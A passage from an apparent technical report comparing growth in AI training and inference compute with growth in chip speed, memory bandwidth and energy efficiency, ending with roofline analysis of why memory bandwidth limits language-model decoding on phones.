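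| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | Important models without the very largest | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2015–2022 | The very largest | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Gholami and colleagues | 2018–2022 | Leading Transformers | 27× | 2.5 months |
| Epoch AI | 2010–2025 | 428 notable models | 4.7× | 5.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Since 2020 | Five largest language models at release | 5× | 5.2 months |

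The newest part of the line depends on what companies disclose. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. At 5 times a year, a new record would by then have stood at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. Either growth had slowed or the larger runs were secret. There is some evidence that developers had changed their approach. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer, OpenAI used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor. (Pretraining is the main training stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text.)

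### Computation and error rate

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) relates computation to accuracy instead of time. Its argument is theoretical. A very flexible network needs more parameters as the number of training examples grows. Training computation is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows with the square of the number of examples. The error of a statistical estimate falls, at best, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data and 16 times the computation. Computation should therefore grow at least as the fourth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error.

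"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" examined 1,058 papers. For image recognition on ImageNet, the computation for a single pass through the network grew as about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9. Halving the error would therefore take about 500 times as much computation. The computing capacity of the training hardware grew as about the 14th power of performance.

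Thompson and colleagues used these relations to forecast the computation needed to cut the error rate of the best image network from 11.5% in 2020 to 5%. They estimated that it would take 100,000 times as much computation and cost about 100 billion dollars on the hardware of the time. This matches the power of 14, because (11.5 ÷ 5)¹⁴ is about 116,000, while the power of 9 would give only 1,800. An exponential curve fitted the data about equally well and implied ten trillion times as much computation. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such costs, and they concluded that progress along current lines was becoming unsustainable.

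Image networks improved with less computation than the relation implied. Google's Noisy Student was the leader when Thompson and colleagues wrote, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.6 × 10²² FLOPs. Meta Pseudo Labels cut the error to 9.8% in 2021 with 1.8 times as much computation as Noisy Student, whereas the power of 14 would have required about 9 times as much. Google's CoCa reached an error of 9.0% in 2022 with 2.8 times as much as Noisy Student, against a predicted 31 times. Both networks' error rates were still far above 5%, so they provide little evidence about the hardest part of the forecast.

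Spending did not stop at the expected limit either. Developers put the money into language models instead. Grok 4's training run used about 5,000 times the 10²³ FLOPs that Thompson and colleagues gave for the best image network of 2020, which put it within a factor of 20 of the 10²⁸ FLOPs they thought nobody would pay for. They correctly predicted that better results would keep requiring more computation, but they greatly underestimated how much companies would buy.

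### Why training figures say little about phones

A device only performs inference, and a developer can increase training FLOPs by using more training examples without changing the network that the device runs.

Epoch AI lists the training computation of Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, at 8.1 × 10²³ FLOPs and that of Llama 3-70B, from April 2024, at 7.9 × 10²⁴. This is almost a tenfold increase in nine months, equivalent to 21 times a year. Both models have 70 billion parameters, so both need about 140 billion FLOPs per token, and a user who replaced one with the other would not need faster hardware.

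A model that fits on a phone can even take more computation to train than one that doesn't. Apple used 4.5 × 10²³ FLOPs to train the on-device model it released in 2024, more than OpenAI used for GPT-3. At 4 bits per parameter, GPT-3 would take up 87 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a typical phone.

Part of the growth in training compute also comes from developers linking more chips together and training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training. Phones can't use either method to run larger models, because a phone has one chip and its owner wants an answer within seconds.

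Frontier trends also describe a shrinking share of models. In 2012, the largest training run among the notable models on Epoch AI's list used about 140 times as much computation as the smallest. In 2023, it used about a billion times as much. A line through the five largest models of each period doesn't describe the rest, including nearly all the models that a phone could run. The wide spread also makes the line through all notable models less informative, since publication date explains only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of their training computation.

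### How inference computation grew

Desislavov and colleagues measured the FLOPs needed to process one input, which is the quantity that matters for a device. They chose image-recognition networks by citations and accuracy on ImageNet, then fitted one line to the most accurate network of each year and another to all the networks.

AlexNet needs 1.42 billion FLOPs per image and gets 56.5% of images right with its single best guess. Meta Pseudo Labels, published in March 2021, needs 1,040 billion and gets 90.2% right. Inference computation rose 730-fold in about eight and a half years, or by a factor of 2.2 a year. Even at the frontier, it grew much more slowly than training computation, which rose about 100,000-fold between the same two networks, or by a factor of 3.9 a year.

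These figures also suggest that the ninth power was too high. From AlexNet to Meta Pseudo Labels, the error fell by a factor of 4.4 while operations per image rose 730-fold, which corresponds to a power of about 4.4. Part of the difference comes from the fitting method. Thompson and colleagues fitted error against computation, which explained only 43% of the variation in error, and then inverted the slope. Fitting computation against error with the same data would give a power of about 4.

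The line through all networks is much flatter than the line through each year's best, because researchers kept publishing small networks as well. Several of these do roughly as much work as AlexNet:

| Network | Year | Billion FLOPs per image | Correct best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1.42 | 56.5% |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 1.14 | 70.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 1.18 | 74.7% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 2019 | 1.40 | 79.1% |
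| NoisyStudent-B1 | 2019 | 1.40 | 81.5% |

The models in the last two rows have the same design. NoisyStudent-B1 scores higher because its developers trained it on additional images, which increased the computation needed for training but not for inference.

Desislavov and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models that process a text of 128 tokens. The computation used by the most demanding models grew exponentially, while the trend for all models was much flatter, partly because of small designs such as MobileBERT. In both fields, a network that used a great deal of computation typically set a record, and one that used much less matched it within a couple of years. The researchers argue that industry adopts the more efficient network.

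They also estimated energy per input by dividing each network's FLOPs by the FLOPs per joule of NVIDIA GPUs at the time of its release. Energy rose exponentially for the most accurate image networks, but the trend across all image networks was almost flat. For ordinary language models, energy per input may have fallen. These estimates come from GPU specifications and published speeds, not power measurements, and they don't directly apply to phone chips. They also cover a single input, so they leave out any growth in how often people and devices run networks.

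### Language models since 2020

The study by Desislavov and colleagues ends in 2021, before chatbots became widespread. For later language models, the number of parameters is a reasonable estimate of inference computation. Desislavov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between parameters and FLOPs among Transformers, and a model needs about two FLOPs per token for each parameter it uses. The following comparison combines this rule with training figures from Epoch AI.

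| Model | Training FLOPs | Parameters used per token | Billion FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | 350 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion | 1,080 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 405 billion | 810 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 22 billion | 44 |

From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1-405B, training computation grew about 120-fold, or by a factor of 3.2 per year. Computation per token grew 2.3-fold, or by a factor of about 1.2 per year. Alibaba's Qwen3 took 15 times as much computation to train as GPT-3 but uses about an eighth as much per token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. This reduces arithmetic, but the device still needs enough memory to store all 235 billion parameters.

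Four models are too few to establish a trend, and these four are not a random sample. OpenAI and xAI have not published the sizes of GPT-4 and Grok 4, so the largest training runs are missing from the comparison. Total inference computation also depends on how many tokens a model writes for each answer. Still, the known sizes are not evidence that computation per token has grown anywhere near 5 times a year.

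Prices are indirect evidence of how much computation the closed models use. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Cheaper computation probably explains much of this fall, but prices also depend on competition, profit margins and the cost of newer chips, so they cannot be used to calculate the number of FLOPs per token.

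## Trend lines for chips, and how the two rates compare

Training computation for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, while computation per token in large open models has grown slowly. To see whether hardware keeps up with either rate, researchers list chips by release date, take the makers' specifications and fit an exponential curve, much as they do for models. Their estimates of growth in arithmetic speed range from about 1.3 to 2.4 times a year, depending on which chips and number formats they count. Their estimates for memory bandwidth agree on close to 1.2 times a year.

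### NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo and colleagues, most of them at MIT, collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They chose NVIDIA because it has over 90% of the data-centre GPU market, and left out its gaming cards to keep graphics features from distorting the comparison. They fitted an exponential curve to each specification, with the following results.

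| Specification | All 102 GPUs, growth per year | Doubling time | Fastest GPU of each year, growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.62× | 1.43 years | 1.69× | 1.32 years |
| 32-bit speed | 1.51× | 1.67 years | 1.58× | 1.52 years |
| Memory size | 1.23× | 3.29 years | 1.30× | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.23× | 3.41 years | 1.30× | 2.68 years |
| Launch price | 1.15× | 5.0 years | 1.23× | 3.4 years |
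| Rated power | 1.05× | 15 years | 1.09× | 8.5 years |

Power draw looks almost flat across the full list because 60 of the 102 GPUs draw between 200 and 300 watts, and a card in a standard slot can take no more than about 300. Special power supplies let the fastest GPUs exceed that limit, and their power draw rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

The 16-bit rate includes a gain that can happen only once. NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speed for those years. NVIDIA added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. A tenfold gain over 18 years equals growth of about 1.14 times a year, and without it the 16-bit rate would be closer to 1.4 than 1.6.

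The chips in the density comparison above show a similar trend. From the V100, which already had tensor cores, to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 32-fold in nine years, or by a factor of 1.47 a year, while power rose sixfold.

All these speeds are theoretical peaks. If real programs always reached the same fraction of the peak, their speed would grow at the same rate as the peak. But the fraction probably falls as memory lags further behind arithmetic, in which case real programs have sped up more slowly than the table suggests.

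### Memory lags behind arithmetic

Dividing each GPU's 16-bit speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it can perform in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that this ratio grew 32.5% a year, which compounds to about 160-fold over 18 years. A program that kept a 2007 GPU fully busy would leave most of a 2025 GPU idle, unless it did far more arithmetic on each byte it fetched.

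Bandwidth would have grown even more slowly without stacked DRAM. NVIDIA's first GPU with this memory, the P100 of 2016, reached 732 gigabytes per second, while the best earlier design with ordinary graphics memory reached 333. In the MIT data, bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.27 a year among GPUs with stacked memory and about 1.13 a year among the rest.

Gholami and colleagues, whose steep estimates of model growth appear in the previous section, also compiled a 20-year hardware series. Over that period, the peak arithmetic speed of server processors rose 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold, and the bandwidth of interconnects between chips 30-fold, or about 1.73, 1.26 and 1.19 times a year. The arithmetic available per byte of memory traffic therefore rose 600-fold.

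Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth on AI chips doubled about every 4.1 years, growing by a factor of 1.18 a year. The three studies cover different chips and years, and their growth rates for arithmetic speed differ widely, but their rates for memory bandwidth all lie between 1.18 and 1.26. Slow bandwidth growth is therefore the best-supported finding about hardware, and the most relevant one for language models on phones.

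### Moore's law and Huang's law

Moore's law, in its usual form, implies growth of 1.41 times a year, or about 500-fold over 18 years. At the fitted rates, the 32-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs rose about 1,700-fold in that time and their 16-bit speed about 6,100-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore conclude that GPUs outpaced Moore's law. The speed of the fastest GPUs grew at close to the rate of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when shrinking transistors still allowed higher clock speeds without using more power.

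Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, though, and GPU makers also added speed by using larger pieces of silicon, putting two of them in one package, raising the power and giving more of the chip to tensor cores. Memory bandwidth grew about 39-fold, far short of Moore's law, so whether GPUs beat Moore's law depends on which specification limits the program.

"Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, gives a much higher rate for AI chips. The version NVIDIA presented in 2024 runs from the P100, which performed 19 trillion operations per second in 2016, to the B200, which performed 20,000 trillion in 2024. That is an increase of about 1,000-fold in eight years, or 2.4 times a year, with a doubling every 0.8 years.

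The two figures measure different operations. The P100's is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200's is for 4-bit numbers and includes a doubling from skipping zeros. If halving the bits doubles the speed, as it usually does, the shorter numbers account for a factor of 4 and the skipped zeros for a factor of 2. Without these two factors, the gain is 130-fold, or a factor of 1.84 a year.

That is still well above the 1.62 that the full list of GPUs gives, because it starts from the P100, the last flagship without tensor cores, and ends at the B200, which combines two pieces of silicon. Del Sozzo and colleagues reject the law as a forecast and doubt that even their own lower rates will last, because larger packages and shorter number formats are short-term measures whose returns may soon diminish.

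### Why Epoch AI's estimate is lower

Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, which means it grew by a factor of 1.35 a year. The estimate used 47 chips that had trained well-known models between 2010 and 2023, including Google's TPUs, and measured their speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores. A separate list of 1,948 GPUs of all kinds, from 2006 to 2021, gave almost the same rate.

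Two choices explain most of the difference from the MIT figure. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Epoch AI's lists give rarely used chips the same weight as NVIDIA's dominant ones. Epoch AI also fits separate lines for ordinary cores and tensor cores, while the MIT group switches from one to the other once tensor cores are available. When the MIT group compared its results with a later Epoch AI data set of 170 chips, its growth rate was 62% a year at 16 bits against Epoch AI's 36%, and 51% against 28% at 32 bits.

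The dispute is partly about how to count a one-time jump in speed. Epoch AI found that a typical chip runs 16-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores about 8 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on its ordinary cores. At a doubling every 2.3 years, that jump equals about seven years of ordinary progress. Epoch AI reports it separately, while the MIT method includes it in the growth rate.

The MIT figure is the better measure of how much faster the chips in actual use became, because AI developers adopted the new cores and formats. It is a poor guide to the next ten years unless chip makers find another gain of the same size. The growth rate from the V100 to Rubin, 1.47 times a year, is a reasonable middle value because it leaves out the arrival of tensor cores but includes later improvements to them.

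### Speed per watt

A phone maker cannot raise the power budget, so a phone's speed can grow only as fast as the number of operations its chip performs per joule. Three estimates of how fast that number grows for data-centre chips differ considerably.

- Epoch AI found in 2023 that 32-bit speed per watt doubled every 3.0 years, or 1.26 times a year.
- Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the rate for the leading chips at 1.4 times a year, a doubling every two years.
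- Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 1.55 times a year in 16-bit speed per watt among the fastest NVIDIA GPUs.

Over ten years, these rates imply gains of 10, 29 and 82 times. The rates rank in the same order as the speed estimates, and the highest comes from the method that counts the arrival of 16-bit tensor cores as growth.

None of the three covers phone chips. Phones use the same generations of transistors as data-centre chips, and sometimes get them earlier. Apple moved to a 3-nanometre process in 2023, three years before NVIDIA's Rubin. Phones have also had their own one-time gain from adding NPUs. A rate of about 1.4 is plausible for phones, but it remains a guess without power measurements on successive models.

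### Advertised speeds of phone chips

Apple's launch figures are a rough counterpart to NVIDIA's specifications. They give the speed of Apple's NPU, the Neural Engine, in trillions of operations per second.

| Year | iPhone chip | Advertised TOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A11 | 0.6 |
| 2018 | A12 | 5 |
| 2020 | A14 | 11 |
| 2022 | A16 | 17 |
| 2023 | A17 Pro | 35 |
| 2024 | A18 Pro | 35 |

From 2017 to 2024 the Neural Engine's rating rose 58-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. From 2018 to 2024 it rose only 7-fold, or 1.4-fold a year, because the first Neural Engine was small and Apple greatly enlarged the second. The doubling in 2023 is also hard to interpret because Apple did not state a number format, and switching from counting 16-bit operations to 8-bit ones would by itself double the rating.

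Memory bandwidth in the same phones grew more slowly, from about 34 gigabytes per second in 2018 to about 60 in 2024, or a factor of 1.1 a year. At its rated speed, the A12 could perform about 150 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, and the A18 Pro about 580. One company's ratings are limited evidence, but they show arithmetic speed growing faster than memory bandwidth, as it did in the data-centre chips.

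A TOPS rating does not account for number format, memory speed or heat, and it covers only one part of the phone's chip, the NPU. If a network contains a type of layer the NPU does not support, the phone's main processor must run that layer. An app that runs its network entirely on the graphics processor gets no benefit from the NPU. Two phones with the same rating can therefore run the same network at very different speeds.

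### The gap in numbers

The best-known version of the speed gap sets frontier training against a single GPU. Training computation grows 5 times a year and 16-bit GPU speed 1.62 times, so

5 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 3.1

and the shortfall roughly triples each year. After five years it would be about 280-fold. The uncertainty in both rates matters. With the ends of Epoch AI's range for training growth (4 to 6 times a year) and chip growth between 1.35 and 1.62, the yearly factor lies between 2.5 and 4.4. The gap is wide at either end.

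The result is very different for inference, which is what a phone does. Two of the demand rates below come from the previous section. Computation per image in the most accurate image networks grew by a factor of 2.2 a year from 2012 to 2021, and computation per token grew by a factor of 1.2 a year from GPT-3 in 2020 to Llama 3.1-405B in 2024.

| Demand | Growth per year | Hardware | Growth per year | Demand ÷ hardware |
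|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs | 5× | Speed of one GPU | 1.62× | 3.1 |
| Best image networks, per image | 2.2× | Speed per watt | 1.4× | 1.6 |
| Large open language models, per token | 1.2× | Speed per watt | 1.4× | 0.9 |
| Large open language models, per token | 1.2× | Memory bandwidth | 1.23× | 1.0 |

A value above 1 in the last column means that compute demand grew faster than hardware speed. This was true for frontier image networks, though the gap widened at about half the rate seen in the training comparison. For language models, hardware roughly kept up with demand. The token figures come from very few models, but they are enough to show that the yearly factor of 3 does not apply to devices.

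Even if the ratio stays constant, these models may be too large to run on a phone. GPT-3 was far too large for a phone in 2020, and a model of the same size still is today.

### What fills the gap in the data centre

The computation used in frontier training runs has increased roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. Faster GPUs account for a factor of about 16, and developers supplied the remaining 600-fold or so by using more chips and running them for longer.

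Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that share still holds, longer runs multiply compute by about 1.7 a year and larger numbers of chips multiply it by about 1.8, which together make up the missing factor of 3.1.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and finds that their speed doubled every nine months, which is growth of 2.5 times a year. Multiplying this by 1.7 to account for longer training runs gives 4.3 times a year, within Epoch AI's range for growth in training compute. Hardware cost and power needs both doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips that cost 7 billion dollars and needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

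The record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. It draws about 1.1 gigawatts, about as much as a hundred million phones running at full power.

Budgets must grow rapidly to buy chips at this rate, because speed per dollar improves slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew by a factor of 1.41 a year. Epoch AI's estimate for 32-bit speed on AI chips is about the same, a doubling every 2.1 years. Both rates rest on poor price data, since large buyers negotiate privately, and Del Sozzo's group found no usable launch price for about a third of its GPUs. If the 1.41 figure is right, a developer who kept training time constant would have to spend 3.5 times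 as much on hardware each year to match the growth in frontier training compute.

Developers' spending on compute has grown at roughly that pace. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year.

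Data centre operators can get more compute by spending more money. Paying more for a phone buys only a somewhat better chip, so further gains have to come from improvements in chips and neural networks.

### World supply of tokens

Even in a data centre, the chips must serve everyone who uses the models, so total demand for computation can outgrow total supply even if each answer takes no more computation than before. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates both.

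For supply, the article estimates how many tokens per second the world's NVIDIA Blackwell chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimate assumes that each user receives at least 35 tokens per second. It comes from a timing model that Epoch AI adjusted to match 111 measured runs of an earlier version of Kimi.

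The answer depends heavily on the length of the prompt.

| Tokens in the prompt | Tokens in the answer | World output, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Short prompts are typical of ordinary questions. Longer ones represent AI agents, programs that work through tasks in many steps and must reread a growing record of their work. The same chips produce 40 times as much output with the shortest prompts as with the longest.

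Epoch AI estimates that the total arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and their total memory bandwidth by a factor of 4.1, so arithmetic limits long-run growth in capacity to 3.4 times a year. For single chips, the long-term trend is the reverse, with arithmetic speed growing faster than memory bandwidth. One reason for the difference may be that the latest GPUs gained about as much in memory bandwidth as in arithmetic speed. A Blackwell chip can have 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 3.3 for the H100.

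The rate of 3.4 may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing capacity grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year from 2022, but this partly reflects an exceptional surge in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter grew by a factor of roughly 6 a year in 2023 and has grown by about 2.5 a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth of the total stock must eventually slow to match it.

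### World demand for tokens

Demand is much harder to measure because no company publishes the size of the models behind its token counts, so Epoch AI relies on proxies. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year.

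Another proxy is usage by software engineers, the heaviest users. Some at Apple may reportedly spend up to 300 dollars a day on tokens, which buys between 5 and 25 million output tokens depending on the model. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, equivalent to about a million output tokens per person per day. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers used tokens at the Apple or Meta rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

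Dividing 10 by 3.4 gives a yearly gap of about 2.9, nearly the same as the factor for training. The evidence for the 10 is much weaker than the evidence for the 3.4.

The growth rate is based only on the two token counts, which overlap because Google's tokens make up about a quarter of the world total. The estimate for software engineers gives demand at one moment, not a rate of growth. It also applies usage at two rich companies to everyone, and it treats Apple's spending limit as an average.

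A count of tokens is also a poor measure of computation. Google and Exponential View include the tokens that models read, which take much less computation than the tokens they write. A provider that moves its users to a smaller model can process ten times as many tokens without ten times the computation. Epoch AI acknowledges that cheap, efficient models may have made the growth in tokens possible. Falling prices also contributed, so part of the growth would slow if prices rose.

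Current use does not suggest an immediate shortage, at least for short prompts. With 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, about 560 million of the 5 billion tokens per second are output. The Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion per second, 36 times as many. If the ratio of demand to supply grew 2.9-fold each year, demand would catch up in a little over three years.

Capacity is much tighter for agents. If every engineer in the estimate used prompts of 128,000 tokens, chips could produce 500 million output tokens per second, against a demand of up to 4 billion. Companies also use many of the same chips for training and research, which reduces the supply further. Epoch AI therefore expects a shortage soon, mainly for long prompts, and notes that Anthropic has already cut its users' quotas at peak hours.

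Later evidence suggests that computing capacity for AI agents has grown faster than arithmetic speed implies. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for agentic work rose 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li (2026) introduced this index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* because FLOP/s alone is a poor guide to inference. In May, by contrast, Epoch AI's model showed almost the same growth for long and short prompts.

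If supply grew 4.6 times a year while demand grew 10 times, the gap would widen by a factor of 2.2 each year instead of 2.9. Part of the improvement comes from faster links between chips, which don't help a phone that has only one chip.

Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of tokens from the largest models. Providers would reserve those models for valuable work such as programming, and everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones. That would make running a model on a phone more attractive, but only if a model that fits in the phone's memory did the job well enough.

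## Why memory limits a language model on a phone

A phone running a language model spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so how fast it generates text depends on memory bandwidth and model size, and hardly at all on the chip's TOPS rating. A short calculation and tests on phones both support this.

### The time for one step

A processor running a network has two jobs. It fetches numbers from main memory, and it does arithmetic on them. It can do both at once, because it can load the weights of the next layer while it calculates the current one. The step then takes as long as the slower job:

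arithmetic time = FLOPs ÷ peak speed

memory time = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

step time = the longer of the two

Epoch AI uses this rule in its model of data-centre chips. The rule works fairly well even when the two jobs don't overlap, because one usually takes so much longer that adding the other's time changes little.

*Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured the hardware limits of a Xiaomi 15, a phone from 2024. Its GPU performed 4.23 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second and read main memory at about 60 gigabytes per second. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 billion floating-point operations per token, and at 4 bits per parameter its weights occupy 1.5 gigabytes, all of which the GPU must read for each token. The arithmetic takes 1.4 milliseconds and the reading takes 25. If the two overlap, each token takes 25 milliseconds,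 and the arithmetic units are idle for about 94% of that time.

The example uses two number formats because phone software commonly stores weights in 4 bits and converts them to 16 bits just before multiplying. The 4-bit format reduces memory traffic but doesn't change the arithmetic.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

The two times depend on the ratio between a program's arithmetic and its memory traffic, which engineers call arithmetic intensity:

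arithmetic intensity = FLOPs ÷ bytes moved

The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, turns this ratio into a speed limit:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a chart of attainable speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line and then runs flat. The intensity at which it flattens, called the ridge point, equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. Memory limits programs with an intensity below the ridge point, and arithmetic limits programs above it.

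The Xiaomi's GPU has a ridge point of about 70 FLOPs per byte. Its NPU performs more arithmetic, 7.96 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but reads main memory at only 39.7 gigabytes per second, so its ridge point is about 200. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five other devices, including a Raspberry Pi 5 and a laptop with Apple's M1 Pro, and found ridge points between 9 and 38.

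When a chip maker speeds up arithmetic more than memory, the ridge point rises and memory limits more programs. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this happened between NVIDIA's A100 and H100, although the H100 was faster in both respects.

A language model that generates one token at a time uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per token, so its intensity is 2 FLOPs divided by the bytes per weight. That gives 1 FLOP per byte at 16 bits, 2 at 8 bits and 4 at 4 bits, all far below the ridge point of the phone's GPU.

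Image networks do much more arithmetic than language models for each byte they move from memory, because they reuse their weights across the picture. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) puts the intensity of ResNet-50, a common image network, at 67 FLOPs per byte with 8-bit numbers. It rises to 121 if the software merges small operations into the preceding layers, so that fewer intermediate results travel to main memory. On a phone's GPU, arithmetic speed can therefore limit an image network, and growth in TOPS still helps a camera app. The 2018 comparison of image networks with chips was right to treat computing speed as a limit, but it is a poor guide to chatbots.

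### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it.

Both stages rely on attention, the part of the network that uses information from earlier tokens to process each token. For every token, each layer calculates a list of numbers called a key and another called a value. To process a new token, the layer compares a third list, calculated from that token, with all the earlier keys, then mixes the earlier values in proportion to how well their keys match. The keys and values of past tokens never change, so the software saves them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recalculating them. Prefill fills the cache with the prompt's keys and values, and each decode step reads the whole cache and adds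 the keys and values of one token.

During prefill, the processor can load each weight once and apply it to every token in the prompt. With a 256-token prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model needs about 1.5 trillion FLOPs and reads its 1.5 gigabytes of weights once, which is about 1,000 FLOPs per byte. On the Xiaomi's NPU, the arithmetic takes 193 milliseconds at peak speed and the reading takes 38. Arithmetic takes longer than reading for any prompt over about 50 tokens, so a faster NPU shortens the wait before the first word of the answer.

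Decode must read all the weights again for every token, which keeps the intensity at about 4, so memory limits its speed. The fastest processor for prefill can therefore be slower than another at decode. Cai and colleagues found that the NPU was usually fastest at prefill, while the phone's ordinary processor (CPU) was usually fastest at decode, although the CPU's peak arithmetic speed is a small fraction of the NPU's.

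### Two networks with the same arithmetic

Gholami and colleagues tested the effect of memory traffic by running two networks of nearly the same design on one Intel server processor. BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, as in prefill. GPT-2 generated text one token at a time without a prompt, so all its work was decode. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* gives the figures for 128 tokens, with every number stored in 8 bits.

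| Network | FLOPs | Memory traffic | FLOPs per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 22.4 billion | 0.14 GB | 160 |
| GPT-2 | 22.1 billion | 11.1 GB | 2 |

GPT-2 took far longer than BERT-Base at every text length, even though both did almost the same amount of arithmetic. GPT-2's memory traffic was about 80 times as large because it loaded its weights 128 times instead of once.

The experiment is good evidence that a FLOP count alone cannot predict speed, but it does not prove that memory caused the whole difference. The researchers measured the running times but calculated the memory traffic, assuming the processor's fast on-chip memory was large enough to avoid loading the same data repeatedly. Under more realistic assumptions about the chip, BERT-Base's intensity falls from 160 to 106. GPT-2 also ran in 128 separate steps, each adding some software overhead. Gholami and colleagues note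 that their conclusion applies to small batches, and that long prompts or many simultaneous users make a model like GPT-2 behave more like BERT.

### The ceiling on a phone

Because decode reads all the weights for each token, its speed has a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The right bandwidth to use is the one a phone reaches while running a language model, which can be well below the specification. In *Characterizing Mobile SoC for Accelerating Heterogeneous LLM Inference*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured it on Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a phone chip rated at 68 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Bulk copying reached at most 61.9 GB/s. During decode, the CPU, GPU and NPU each reached only 40 to 45 GB/s alone. The researchers' software split each layer between the GPU and the NPU, which raised the total from 43.3 GB/s with the GPU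 alone to 59.5 GB/s.

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Ceiling with the GPU alone | Ceiling with GPU and NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 29 tokens/s | 40 tokens/s |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 11 tokens/s | 15 tokens/s |
| 70 billion, if it fitted | 35 GB | 1.2 tokens/s | 1.7 tokens/s |

Chen and colleagues' software came close to these limits, with 14.0 tokens per second on an 8-billion-parameter model and 29.9 on a 3-billion-parameter one. Small models probably fall further short because their steps are shorter, so fixed delays take up a larger share of each one. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed that feels acceptable, which makes the 3-billion-parameter model borderline on this phone and the 8-billion-parameter model too slow. However, 15 tokens per second is faster than most people read.

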